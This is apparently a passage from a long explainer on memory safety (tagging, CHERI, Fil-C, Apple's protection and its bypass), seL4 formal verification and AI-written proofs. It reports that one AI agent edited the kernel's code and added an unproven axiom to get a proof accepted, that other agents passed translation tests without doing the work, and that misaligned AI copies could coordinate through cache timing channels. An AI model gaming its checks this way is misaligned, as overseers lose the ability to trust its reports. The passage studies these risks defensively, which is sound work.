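The C version of the to-do list failed because nothing compared `n` with the length of the list. When a function receives a list through a pointer, the compiler can't add that comparison itself, because a C pointer holds only an address. Bounds annotations supply the missing length. With an extension that Apple developed for the Clang compiler, a programmer can write:

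```c
void set_task(char **__counted_by(count) tasks, int count,
              int n, char *text) {
    tasks[n] = text;     /* the compiler adds a check of n against count */
}
```

If `n` is out of range, the program halts, as it would in Rust. Programmers can annotate one file at a time, so most of the cost is their labour. The annotations cover only bounds, so if the program has already freed the list, `count` may still be correct and the access will go ahead.

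C++ programs can often get bounds checks more easily, because they keep much of their data in standard-library containers that record their own length. A hardened standard library checks each access against this length. Developers turn it on with a compiler setting and rebuild. Google reported in 2024 that the checks slowed its production services by 0.3% on average and exposed more than 1,000 bugs. The checks do not cover accesses through raw pointers or prevent most use-after-free errors.

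Fil-C, a compiler created by Filip Pizlo, guards against both out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory. With each pointer, it keeps a hidden record of the object that the pointer may access, which the program cannot alter. Code added by the compiler checks this record before every access and halts the program if the address is outside the object or the program has freed the object. A garbage collector prevents the program from reusing freed memory while an old pointer could still reach it.

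Most C programs need few changes to work with Fil-C, but Pizlo says they run about 1.5 times slower in good cases and about four times slower in bad ones. Every library in the program must also be compiled with Fil-C. These constraints may be acceptable for a small server or a command-line tool, but probably not for a browser. Fil-C isn't meant for kernels or firmware. It also does not detect an overflow from one field of an object into the next, because both fields belong to the same object.

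### Pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing in 2010, moves such records into the processor. A CHERI pointer, called a capability, has 128 bits instead of the 64 usual on modern computers. It contains the address, the bounds of the memory it may reach, and permissions such as read-only. The processor checks all of these on every access.

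The processor also uses one hidden bit per 16 bytes of memory to record whether those bytes hold a valid capability. If a program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the bit, and the result can no longer be used as a pointer. Programs can make new capabilities only from existing ones, and a new capability can't have wider bounds or more permissions than the original. An attacker therefore can't forge a pointer by guessing its value, even with unlimited attempts.

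Preventing use-after-free errors takes extra work, because a capability remains valid after the program frees the memory it points to. The operating system can hold back freed memory, find and revoke the capabilities that point to it, and only then release the memory for reuse. These searches take time, and capabilities use more memory than ordinary pointers.

Programs have to be recompiled for CHERI, and code that stores pointers as ordinary integers needs changes. When Watson, Laurie and Richardson moved about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI in 2021, they changed roughly 1,600 lines, or about 0.026%. The hardware is a much bigger obstacle. Arm has built a research prototype called Morello, but the processors in ordinary phones, laptops and servers don't support CHERI.

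### Memory tagging and its odds

Memory tagging gives a weaker guarantee, but people can already buy devices that use it. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. Tom's Hardware explains that the processor labels each 16-byte slice of memory with a 4-bit tag. When a program requests memory, the allocator that supplies it picks one of the 16 tags and puts it on both the memory and spare bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on each access.

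Suppose the to-do list has tag 3 and the memory after it, which includes place 10, has tag 9. A write to place 10 uses a pointer with tag 3, so the processor blocks it. An allocator can guarantee that such writes are blocked by always giving neighbouring blocks of memory different tags. It also changes the tag when it reuses freed memory, which catches many use-after-free errors.

The tags take 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or about 3%. Tagging all the memory on a phone with 8 gigabytes would take 256 megabytes. Devlieghere notes in *Enabling MTE for the LLDB Test Suite* that tagging uses far less processor time and memory than software tools such as AddressSanitizer, which developers use to find memory errors during testing.

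A wrong access to some unrelated piece of memory has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting a matching tag. If an attacker can keep trying and the tags change at random each time, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (15/16)ᵏ.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 11 | 51% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 47 | 95% |

If the tags stayed the same, the attacker could try all 16 values in turn and be certain of success. An attack that needs two independent correct guesses has a 1 in 256 chance of success, and each further guess it needs lowers that chance.

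This is why a program should stop at the first mismatch. A crash limits the attacker to one attempt and leaves a record to investigate. But many servers automatically restart a crashed program within a second, which could allow 47 attempts in under a minute. Limiting restarts keeps the odds close to those in the first row. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with some industrial controllers, the owner has to weigh the risk of a crash against the risk of a takeover.

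MTE also has an asynchronous mode, in which the program keeps running for a while before the processor reports a mismatch. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* rejects this mode because an attacker could use the delay.

With 1,000 machines, however, an attacker who made one attempt on each would expect to get past the check on about 62. The other 938 would crash, which should alert someone, but an attacker who needs only one machine would already be past its check.

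Attackers can also learn the tag instead of guessing it. Processors work ahead on instructions they may later discard, and the timing of this work can reveal secrets. Apple cites research showing that attackers could learn tags this way on Google's Pixel phones and bypass MTE in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

### What Apple added

Apple spent five years on Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The system combines an improved version of MTE with safer memory allocators and measures to keep the tags secret.

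The allocators sort data by type and keep different types on separate pages of memory, 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone. After a program frees an object, an attacker usually can't get data of a more useful type placed in the same spot. Pages are too large to separate small objects of the same type, so Apple uses tags for those. This division also reduces the number of tag checks, so programs slow down less.

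In the original MTE, the processor didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could overflow from tagged memory into untagged memory without guessing a tag. Apple worked with Arm to close this gap. Apple also designed its chips so that a tag's value can't affect speculative execution, and it frequently reseeds the generator that picks the tags.

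Apple describes the effect on performance as minimal but gives no figure. It says the protection took an extraordinary share of the chip's resources, including area, speed and memory for tags. The protection covers the kernel and more than 70 system processes. Developers of other apps have to turn it on themselves.

Apple's attack team tried to adapt real exploit chains, the series of flaws that spyware makers combine to take over a phone, but could not rebuild any of them, even by substituting new flaws. Apple acknowledged that some errors survive, such as an overflow within a single allocation, but considered them extremely rare. Less than a year later, outside researchers bypassed the protection on a Mac.

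### Full control of a Mac in five days

The security company Calif announced in May 2026 that it had gained root access from an ordinary user account on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip and memory tagging enabled in the kernel. Bruce Dang found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, helped find the flaws and develop the exploit. Calif's researchers write that the model found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past Apple's new protection took human expertise. Cult of Mac reports that an Apple spokeswoman responded that the company takes such reports very seriously.

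Apple released fixes on 27 July, twelve weeks after the exploit first worked. *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) then described the two flaws, both in code that lets a Mac use files on a server. In one, the kernel trusted a label in the server's reply and treated a piece of data as a different type from the one it had created. In the other, the kernel gave a program a block of memory without clearing it or checking that the server had filled it, which revealed the memory's previous contents.

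Tagging checks whether a pointer matches the memory it reaches, but not whether the program interprets the memory's contents correctly or whether those contents are left over from an earlier use. Both original mistakes could therefore happen without a mismatched tag. The exploit also changed only data, so defences that stop attackers from redirecting a program's execution had less to detect. Safe Rust rules out both mistakes, although kernel code of this kind would probably need some unsafe blocks.

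Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits Calif with finding both flaws and four other people or teams with also finding the first, so that flaw was not especially well hidden. The notice says only that an app might be able to use it to crash the system. An administrator who ranked updates by stated effect could easily have left this one until later. ironPeak warns that another flaw credited to Calif, which Apple fixed in macOS 26.5, was not part of the attack.

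An attacker would first have needed a way to run code on the Mac, so this was only one step in an attack. Calif's researchers are also experts in this work. After they published the flaws as a challenge, *Calif MIE, Part I* described an attempt to have an AI agent do the same work using the Kimi K3 model. In five days, the agent got only part of the way to full control. Calif had used a different model, so we can infer little from this result about what the strongest models can do alone.

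iPhones followed in the autumn. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that researchers got past the same protection there and that Apple responded with an update. On 3 November, Calif showed a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, which disables some features to protect people at high risk, such as journalists. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, the attack arrived in a PDF sent over AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files with nearby devices. AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) adds that it survived an update to iOS 27.2.

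Apple designed the protection to make attacks more expensive, and Calif agrees that it was not meant to be unbeatable. Five days of work by a small team still seems cheap compared with the millions of dollars that Apple says spyware makers spend on an exploit chain. The comparison is rough, because a full chain needs more than one exploit, but it suggests that defenders should treat tagging as a way to delay attackers. A new way around the tags could also help an attacker exploit many different flaws on every device with the same protection.

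### Confining code that an attacker has taken over

Developers sandbox a component on the assumption that it will eventually fail. The operating system runs it as a separate process with very few rights. An image decoder, for example, only needs to receive a file and return a picture, so its sandbox can deny it access to the network and the user's documents. An attacker who exploits the decoder can then do little except return a false picture or try to escape the sandbox.

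Most of the component's code can stay as it is, but developers have to separate the component from the rest of the program and pass data between the two. This uses memory and adds delay, as Google found with its GIF decoder. Firefox uses a lighter method for some C libraries. Its developers compile them through WebAssembly, a format that keeps a library's memory accesses inside a fixed region, so the library can stay in the same process.

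A sandbox can fail through the kernel that enforces it, which is one reason to want a kernel with a proof of isolation. It can also fail through services outside the sandbox, which a confined program still needs for things like sound or printing. *Who needs permissions and the orange dot that never lit* (Tsytsarkin, 2026) describes a flaw in the audio service on Apple's devices. The service trusted what an app reported about its own identity, so a sandboxed app could pose as the service and record from the microphone after the user had refused permission. On an earlier version of the system, the orange recording light stayed off. Apple fixed the flaw in August 2026.

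No memory error was involved, and this seems to be common. Apple lists seven flaws in the macOS 26.6 notice that could let an app "break out of its sandbox". Six were errors in permissions, access rules or file path handling, and one was an integer overflow, where a number becomes too large for its storage. Memory errors in the kernel can also allow an escape, but the notice describes them by other effects, such as crashing the system. A team that relies on a sandbox therefore needs to review the services around it, even if they are all written in a memory-safe language.

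### Comparison with rewriting

| Measure | Rollout | New hardware? | Running cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened C++ library | One rebuild | No | 0.3% at Google | Blocks out-of-bounds access through checked containers |
| Bounds annotations | File by file | No | Usually small | Blocks out-of-bounds access in annotated code |
| Type-sorting allocator | System update | No | Little or none | None, but makes exploits harder |
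| Fil-C | Rebuild of a program and all its libraries | No | 1.5 to 4 times slower | Blocks access outside an object or after freeing it |
| Memory tagging | As owners replace devices | Yes | Small for users, large in chip design | Catches a random wrong access 15 times in 16 |
| CHERI | Waits for mainstream chips | Yes | Larger pointers, searches of memory | Blocks access outside a pointer's bounds |
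| Sandbox | One component at a time | No | Extra memory and delay | Limits damage if the kernel and outside services hold |
| Rewrite in Rust | Days to years per component | No | Usually about the same as C | Rules out memory errors outside unsafe code |

The software measures can spread quickly. Apple introduced its safer kernel allocator in iOS 15, and The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) estimates that it covered 95% of the kernel-level code by iOS 16, a year later. Jamf's *MTE as a microscope* notes that this layer also protects older devices that lack tagging.

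Apple says memory tagging requires an A19 or M5 chip or later. If people kept their phones for five years and bought them at a steady rate, two-fifths of phones would have the protection two years after its launch. For factory equipment that lasts 20 years, the share would be a tenth. These lifetimes are invented, but they show why a hardware measure can take longer to reach most devices than a large code translation such as Bun's takes to finish.

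Rewriting protects one component at a time, while a new chip or allocator can protect thousands of programs, including some whose source code is lost. Apple does both, using its memory-safe language Swift for new code and selected rewrites. For a C library that has to stay, a defender could first add whatever bounds checks a rebuild allows, then sandbox the library if it reads untrusted files. Tagging is worth having when the hardware is due for replacement anyway. Fil-C is worth trying if the program would still be fast enough at half its speed or less, since it is the only one of these measures that blocks both overflows and use-after-free errors on existing hardware.

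## Building on a formally verified kernel

A sandbox is no more secure than the kernel that enforces it. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that such systems contain thousands of faults.

seL4, which Heiser helped to create, is a microkernel: it does only the few jobs that need full control of the hardware and leaves the rest, including device drivers and file systems, to ordinary programs. That keeps it to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines. In 2009 it became the first general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

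### From specification to machine code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail. They expressed all three in Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running sequence of instructions) goes next, shows how the levels differ:

| Layer | Size in 2009 | What the scheduler does |
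|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Picks any thread that is ready to run, or idles |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Searches queues of threads from the highest priority down |
| C code | 8,700 lines | Makes the same search, using pointers and arrays |

A lower layer refines a higher one if the higher one allows everything the lower one can do. The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, so a scheduler that always picks the ready thread with the highest priority refines it. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

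The 2009 proof covered the kernel's C code but assumed that the compiler was correct. Compilers have bugs, and C is ambiguous enough that a compiler may interpret a line differently from the proof. A later tool checks that the compiled binary matches the C code's behavior as defined in the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues include this step in their fuller account, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports that RISC-V, an open processor design, was the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof.

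### A refinement proof in miniature

Suppose a kernel manages ten numbered places, and programs ask it for a free one. The specification keeps a set called *Free* of numbers from 0 to 9 and defines one operation:

> **take:** If *Free* is empty, return "none". Otherwise choose any number in *Free*, remove it and return it.

The C code uses an array instead of a set:

```c
int used[10];                    /* 0 means free, 1 means taken */

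int take(void) {
    for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)
        if (!used[i]) { used[i] = 1; return i; }
    return -1;                   /* no place is free */
}
```

The proof starts by stating when the two descriptions match. Here a state *a* of the specification matches a state *c* of the C program, written R(*a*, *c*), if *Free* contains exactly those numbers *i* for which `used[i]` is 0. The proof then has to establish this for every pair of states:

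If R(*a*, *c*) holds and the code can go from *c* to *c*′, then the specification can go from *a* to some *a*′ with the same result, and R(*a*′, *c*′) holds.

If some place is free, the loop stops at the lowest free number. That number is in *Free*, so the specification allows that choice. Afterwards, both descriptions show the place as taken. If no place is free, the code returns −1, which stands for "none", and nothing changes. Since the two descriptions match at the start and every call preserves the match, they still match after any number of calls.

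Suppose the programmer had written `i <= 10`. With all ten places taken, the loop would read `used[10]`, which lies past the end of the array. The proof also has to show that every memory access is valid, so nobody could complete it. A test that filled all ten places might still pass, because the function returns −1 if the memory just after the array holds a nonzero value.

Most of the work in a real proof comes from invariants, which are facts that must always hold. If the programmer added a counter of free places to save time, the proof would need to show that the counter always equals the number of zeros in `used`, and that no other operation in the kernel can make the two differ. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first and longer of the two refinement steps.

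The proof allows user programs to do anything with the memory they can access, so it covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow one of its buffers. The specification could still be wrong, though it is easier to review than the C code because it is about a third the size when both are in Isabelle's notation.

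### What the security theorems guarantee

A kernel could follow its specification and still let one program read another's secrets, if the specification allowed it. Further theorems therefore deal with what the specification allows.

seL4 controls access through capabilities. CHERI's capabilities are pointers that the processor checks, whereas seL4's are records that the kernel keeps, each combining a reference to an object with the rights to use it. A program can't use an object without a capability for it. Suppose a designer gives a camera program a capability to send messages to a navigation program, and no other access to it. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the theorems then guarantee that:

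- the camera program can never gain more authority than the designer's policy gives it (authority confinement)
- whatever it does, it can change nothing in the navigation program except its message buffer and whether it is waiting or running (integrity)
- it can't learn anything about the navigation program that the policy doesn't permit (confidentiality)

seL4 also protects availability. The kernel allocates no memory of its own accord, so a program that wants the kernel to create something for it has to supply the memory from its own share. It can't use up memory that belongs to another program.

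The kernel's integrity and confidentiality guarantees depend on how the system is configured. If the policy gives two components write access to each other, the integrity guarantee doesn't protect them from each other. Confidentiality holds only between "domains", groups of threads that the kernel runs in separate time slots. For some configurations, the developers have also verified a program that sets up the system from a written description of what each component may access.

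seL4's proofs also depend on the processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of seL4's verification, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026. Two months earlier, it had proved functional correctness on RISC-V for a version of seL4 that can limit each task's processor time. Cars and other machines need such limits when a safety-critical task shares a processor with less important ones.

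### What lies outside the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the kernel's proofs to hold. On Arm, the proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code and some 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. They also assume that the hardware works as its formal model predicts and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Devices such as network cards are a particular risk because many can write directly to memory, so one that misbehaves could overwrite the kernel. Designers have to verify the drivers for such devices or use hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach.

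The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified kernel code over the same period. The developers are reporting on their own work, but the comparison is informative because both kinds of code belong to the same small kernel and the developers test both.

Some flaws outside the proofs were serious. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes one in 32-bit Arm systems, where a program with enough capabilities could crash the whole machine by requesting cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The flaw affected every earlier version, including verified configurations, because the proofs assumed cache maintenance was correct. In an unverified configuration for x86 processors, a malicious virtual machine and its monitor could together run their own code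 inside the kernel.

The next release fixed more flaws of this kind, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting some of them. An AI attacker would probably search the same places, but those places are at least small and documented, so defenders know where to concentrate their review.

### What the proof cost

Klein and colleagues spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the seL4 kernel and about 20 on the proof. Of the 20, about nine went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. The proof came to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C.

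Student projects and work on a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the kernel's C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or a misread specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

The team estimated that proving a similar kernel with the same methods would take about six person-years. Heiser considers the original effort no greater than that of conventional high-assurance development, but thinks it is justified only for a component that many systems can reuse. He also cites research showing that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification quadruples the work. Even if effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code, proving 20 million lines at seL4's rate of about 790 lines per person-year would take some 25,000 person-years.

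Changes to the kernel also require changes to the proof. The original project had several examples:

| Change to the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New system call that combines existing ones (a day's programming) | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces (several person-months) | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
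| A new kind of single-use capability (under 5% of the code) | About one person-year |

The last change was small but broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Making proofs easier to write would therefore help maintain existing proofs as well as create new ones, and researchers have begun testing AI systems on seL4's theorems.

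### An attack on a helicopter in flight

A verified kernel can protect a much larger system because it acts as the single barrier in the earlier calculation of the coverage burden. The other components may contain flaws, but an attacker who breaks into one still has to get through the kernel, or misuse a channel the designer left open, to reach another.

DARPA tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its test vehicles included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by seL4's developers, reports that DARPA hired professional penetration testers to attack the original version in 2013. They gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it wherever they liked.

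The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for talking to the ground station and running the camera. All the mission computer's functions ran as a single application on Linux. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

1. They moved the whole Linux system into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself but made the next steps possible.
2. They split the software between separate virtual machines, with only the communication channels it needed.
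3. They replaced the code for communication, cryptography and mission control with small components that ran directly on seL4. They wrote these in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
4. They assessed how far they could trust each component and what an attacker could do by taking it over.

In February 2017 the rebuilt helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked it. The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the organisers had given them root access to the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter, and the pilot never touched the controls.

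Giving the attackers root access made this a good test of containment, because they didn't have to spend time looking for a first flaw. But the comparison with 2013 doesn't show how much of the improvement came from seL4, since the engineers had also redesigned the software and rewritten important parts in a safer language. An attacker in the camera's virtual machine could still send false data through the permitted channel, so the mission software had to check whatever it received.

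DARPA repeated the challenge in public in 2021, when it invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone that used seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

### Why seL4 is hard to use

seL4 has no file system, no networking and almost no drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Developers who choose it have to find or build everything else. For more than ten years this took rare expertise, and most successful products came from teams that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university, UNSW Sydney.

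Ready-made systems on top of seL4 are starting to change this. UNSW's LionsOS, for devices such as vehicles and industrial controllers, consists of small modules that seL4 isolates from one another. Its driver for one Ethernet controller, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. If nobody has written a new driver, LionsOS can run the Linux one in a virtual machine. This is somewhat slower, and Heiser advises against it for safety-critical devices, but a flaw in the driver can't compromise the rest of the system.

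Proving a driver correct is harder than the driver's length suggests, because the proof needs an accurate description of the device. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes a project in which the software company Galois verified an existing Ethernet driver in C against a model based on the manufacturer's datasheet. Datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so a group at UNSW is deriving its device descriptions from the circuit designs of open hardware instead.

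A verified kernel can still be fast. Speed matters because isolated components exchange messages constantly, so a slow kernel would slow the whole system. In 2009, a one-way message took 224 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a similar kernel that used hand-written assembly code. The proof didn't yet cover the fast route for messages, but the seL4 team verified it later.

seL4's proofs apply only to a single processor core. An unverified multicore version runs one kernel across all cores but lets only one core into it at a time, which can add around 50% to the time critical operations take. UNSW researchers prefer to run a separate kernel on each core. This avoids the delay and should be easier to verify, but the proof isn't finished.

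### Secrets that leak through timing

The confidentiality theorem doesn't cover information that leaks through the time an operation takes. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains how two programs with no shared memory can still communicate through a cache, the small, fast memory in which a processor keeps recently used data. Call them the spy and the victim:

1. The spy reads its own data, which fills part of the cache.
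2. The victim runs. Which data it reads depends on a secret, and this data pushes some of the spy's out of the cache.
3. The spy reads its data again and times each read. The slow ones reveal which parts of the cache the victim used, and so something about the secret.

Both programs have accessed only their own memory. If the victim contains malicious code, it can also send information this way on purpose. Two copies of a misaligned AI in separate components could in principle use such a channel to coordinate.

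The remedy under development is called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own part of the larger caches and flushes the small caches that programs have to share whenever it switches between them. The time flushing takes depends on what the last program did, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time before it starts the next one.

Ordinary processors don't fully support this. Sison reports that the x86 and Arm chips his group tested had no way to flush some of their internal state. With ETH Zürich, the group has worked on a RISC-V processor that has an instruction to flush this state and wait for the fixed time. The group is also trying to prove that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware. At the summit in September 2026, Sison reported that a new approach had removed the main reason this work kept breaking seL4's existing proofs.

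If a public program may send data to a secret one but not receive any from it, the secret program's reads can still change the shared cache in ways the public program can measure. Preventing this requires flushing selected parts of the larger caches, which the RISC-V processor also supports.

### The gap between the kernel and its programs

seL4's proofs don't yet give programmers everything they need to prove their own programs correct. Suppose a program calls the kernel to wait for a signal. From the manual, its developer would expect that when the call returns, the signal has arrived and the program's other data hasn't changed. To prove the program correct, the developer needs this as a theorem: if certain conditions hold before the call, certain others hold after it.

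The existing proof shows that the kernel follows its specification each time it runs. But a call that waits involves several runs. The kernel first suspends the program, then handles any number of requests from others, and finally wakes the program when another one sends the signal. A proof covering the whole call must also show that nothing in between disturbed what the program relies on. Sison found no earlier project that had proved this for a call that waits for another program. In 2026 his group had almost finished the proofs for a few cases.

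In the meantime, a proof about a program on seL4 has to assume that these calls behave as the manual describes. A proof of part of Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4, made this assumption. The assumption matters for components that must themselves be trusted, such as the one that handled the helicopter's encryption keys. It doesn't weaken the isolation theorems, which hold whether or not the programs are correct.

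### Where seL4 runs now

The Chinese carmaker NIO has sold cars with seL4 since it launched the ONVO L60 in 2024. Heiser also lists national security systems, autonomous aircraft and a product for communication between aircraft and the ground. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 since 2016 and pays for some of the verification. At the 2026 summit, ABB described an evaluation of seL4 for equipment that protects and controls energy and transport systems, and other speakers presented work on satellites and military robots.

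These uses are still few compared with those of older microkernels. BlackBerry's QNX, which has no comparable proof and has had critical vulnerabilities, is in more than 275 million cars.

Regulation may help seL4 spread. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will rely on technical standards for different kinds of product. June Andronick of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation found that the draft standard for operating systems didn't mention formal verification. A company using a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her proposals to recognise proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard isn't final yet.

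## Having AI write the proofs

seL4's creators spent about 20 person-years on their proof. In 2026 two researchers at MIT proved theorems about a different kernel, roughly three quarters its size, in 102 days, with AI agents writing the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, give a full account, including the parts the agents did badly. Other teams have tried AI on seL4's own theorems, on short programs and on the code of the messaging app Signal.

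### Why the author need not be trusted

When agents translated C into Rust, people judged the result mainly by tests, and some agents passed the tests without doing the work. A proof is harder to fake. If the proof assistant accepts every step, it doesn't matter whether an expert or an unreliable model wrote the proof. A failed attempt only wastes computing time. Defenders could even use proofs from a model they suspected of being misaligned, as long as they understood the theorem and controlled the checking.

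The software that checks the proofs can be small. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that the Lean proof assistant has a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently.

An agent can still cheat by changing what it has to prove. During the MIT project, one agent missed a bug in the function it was working on, edited the kernel's code and added an axiom, which is a statement the proof assistant accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore run a command that lists every axiom their final theorem depends on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) also recommends extra tests before anyone relies on Lean code written by AI.

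### From error message to repair

Suppose a program keeps a count of its free memory, and an agent has to prove that taking `n` bytes and giving them back restores the count. In Lean, it might write:

```lean
theorem restore (free n : Nat) : free - n + n = free := by
  omega
```

The command `omega` proves simple facts of arithmetic. Here it fails and reports a possible counterexample. The type `Nat` has no negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero. With 3 bytes free and `n` equal to 5, the left side is 0 + 5, which is 5 instead of 3. The agent can add a condition:

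```lean
theorem restore (free n : Nat) (h : n ≤ free) : free - n + n = free := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this version, but any proof that uses the theorem must now show that `n` is at most `free`. If part of the program never checks this, the proof of that part will probably fail and expose a bug. Often, though, the statement is right and only the proof needs repair, for example because the agent chose the wrong command.

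He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, automated this loop for seL4's theorems, which are in Isabelle. One theorem states that swapping two capabilities leaves no dangling pointers in the kernel. The experts' proof has three steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both failed to write a whole proof, even after several rounds of error messages, partly because they cited theorems that don't exist. He and colleagues' system works one step at a time:

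1. A small language model, trained on 181,887 steps from existing seL4 proofs, reads what remains to be proved and suggests 128 possible next steps.
2. Isabelle tries them. If a step cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the system substitutes real ones with similar names. If the command was wrong, it tries other common commands with the same theorems.
3. Other tools search for counterexamples to whatever each step leaves to prove. The system drops any branch that has one, along with duplicates.
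4. The system continues from up to five of the most promising positions. If the search fails, it passes the best 16 to Sledgehammer, an older tool that finds Isabelle proofs automatically.

The system scores a position reached after *L* steps by the model's average confidence in those steps:

score = (1/*L*) Σ log *p*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to step *aₜ* in position *sₜ*. Dividing by *L* reduces the bias against long proofs. For one theorem about overflow in machine arithmetic, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Removing duplicates and branches with counterexamples left about 2,250.

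### Tests on seL4 and on short programs

The system by He and colleagues proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in their test, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. AutoReal, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, writes a complete proof without consulting Isabelle along the way. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The best earlier language-model result the paper cites was 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems. Since the tests used different theorems, these rates don't show which method is best.

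Many seL4 theorems have very short proofs, so a success rate overstates how much work the AI can do. The theorems that He and colleagues' system proved account for only 36.2% of the lines in the experts' proofs. The system proved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose original proofs exceed ten lines.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save 79.8% of expert effort when people write the start of a proof and the AI finishes it. But this estimate gives every theorem equal weight, and almost all of the saving comes from the 77.6% of theorems that needed no human help. Even with the first 90% of each expert proof supplied, the system finished only 86% of the theorems.

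Re-proving an existing theorem is also easier than verifying new software. A proof is already known to exist, and seL4's engineers have already chosen the definitions and invariants and broken the argument into manageable theorems. AutoReal receives the relevant definitions and supporting theorems with each task. Both models were also trained on other seL4 proofs. The system by He and colleagues proved 89% of the theorems in a randomly chosen test set, but only 69.8% in a set from parts of the project missing from its training data.

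In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, an agent reads a description in English, writes a specification in Lean, writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), Sosso, Arora and Spitters repeated the test with newer agents and found that 80 of the benchmark's own specifications were arguably wrong. Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model wrote a program and proved it correct for 70 of the 78 problems without such defects.

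When Claude Code worked from its own specifications, it succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible problems (96.2%). The agent itself judged whether those specifications were reasonable, although Sosso and colleagues inspected its work. Each problem requires only a single function, so the results are weak evidence about large programs with many interacting parts.

### The xv6 proof

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, and Kaashoek is one of its authors. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and nobody designed it to be easy to verify. Unlike seL4, the kernel contains a file system and device drivers. It also runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's proofs don't cover.

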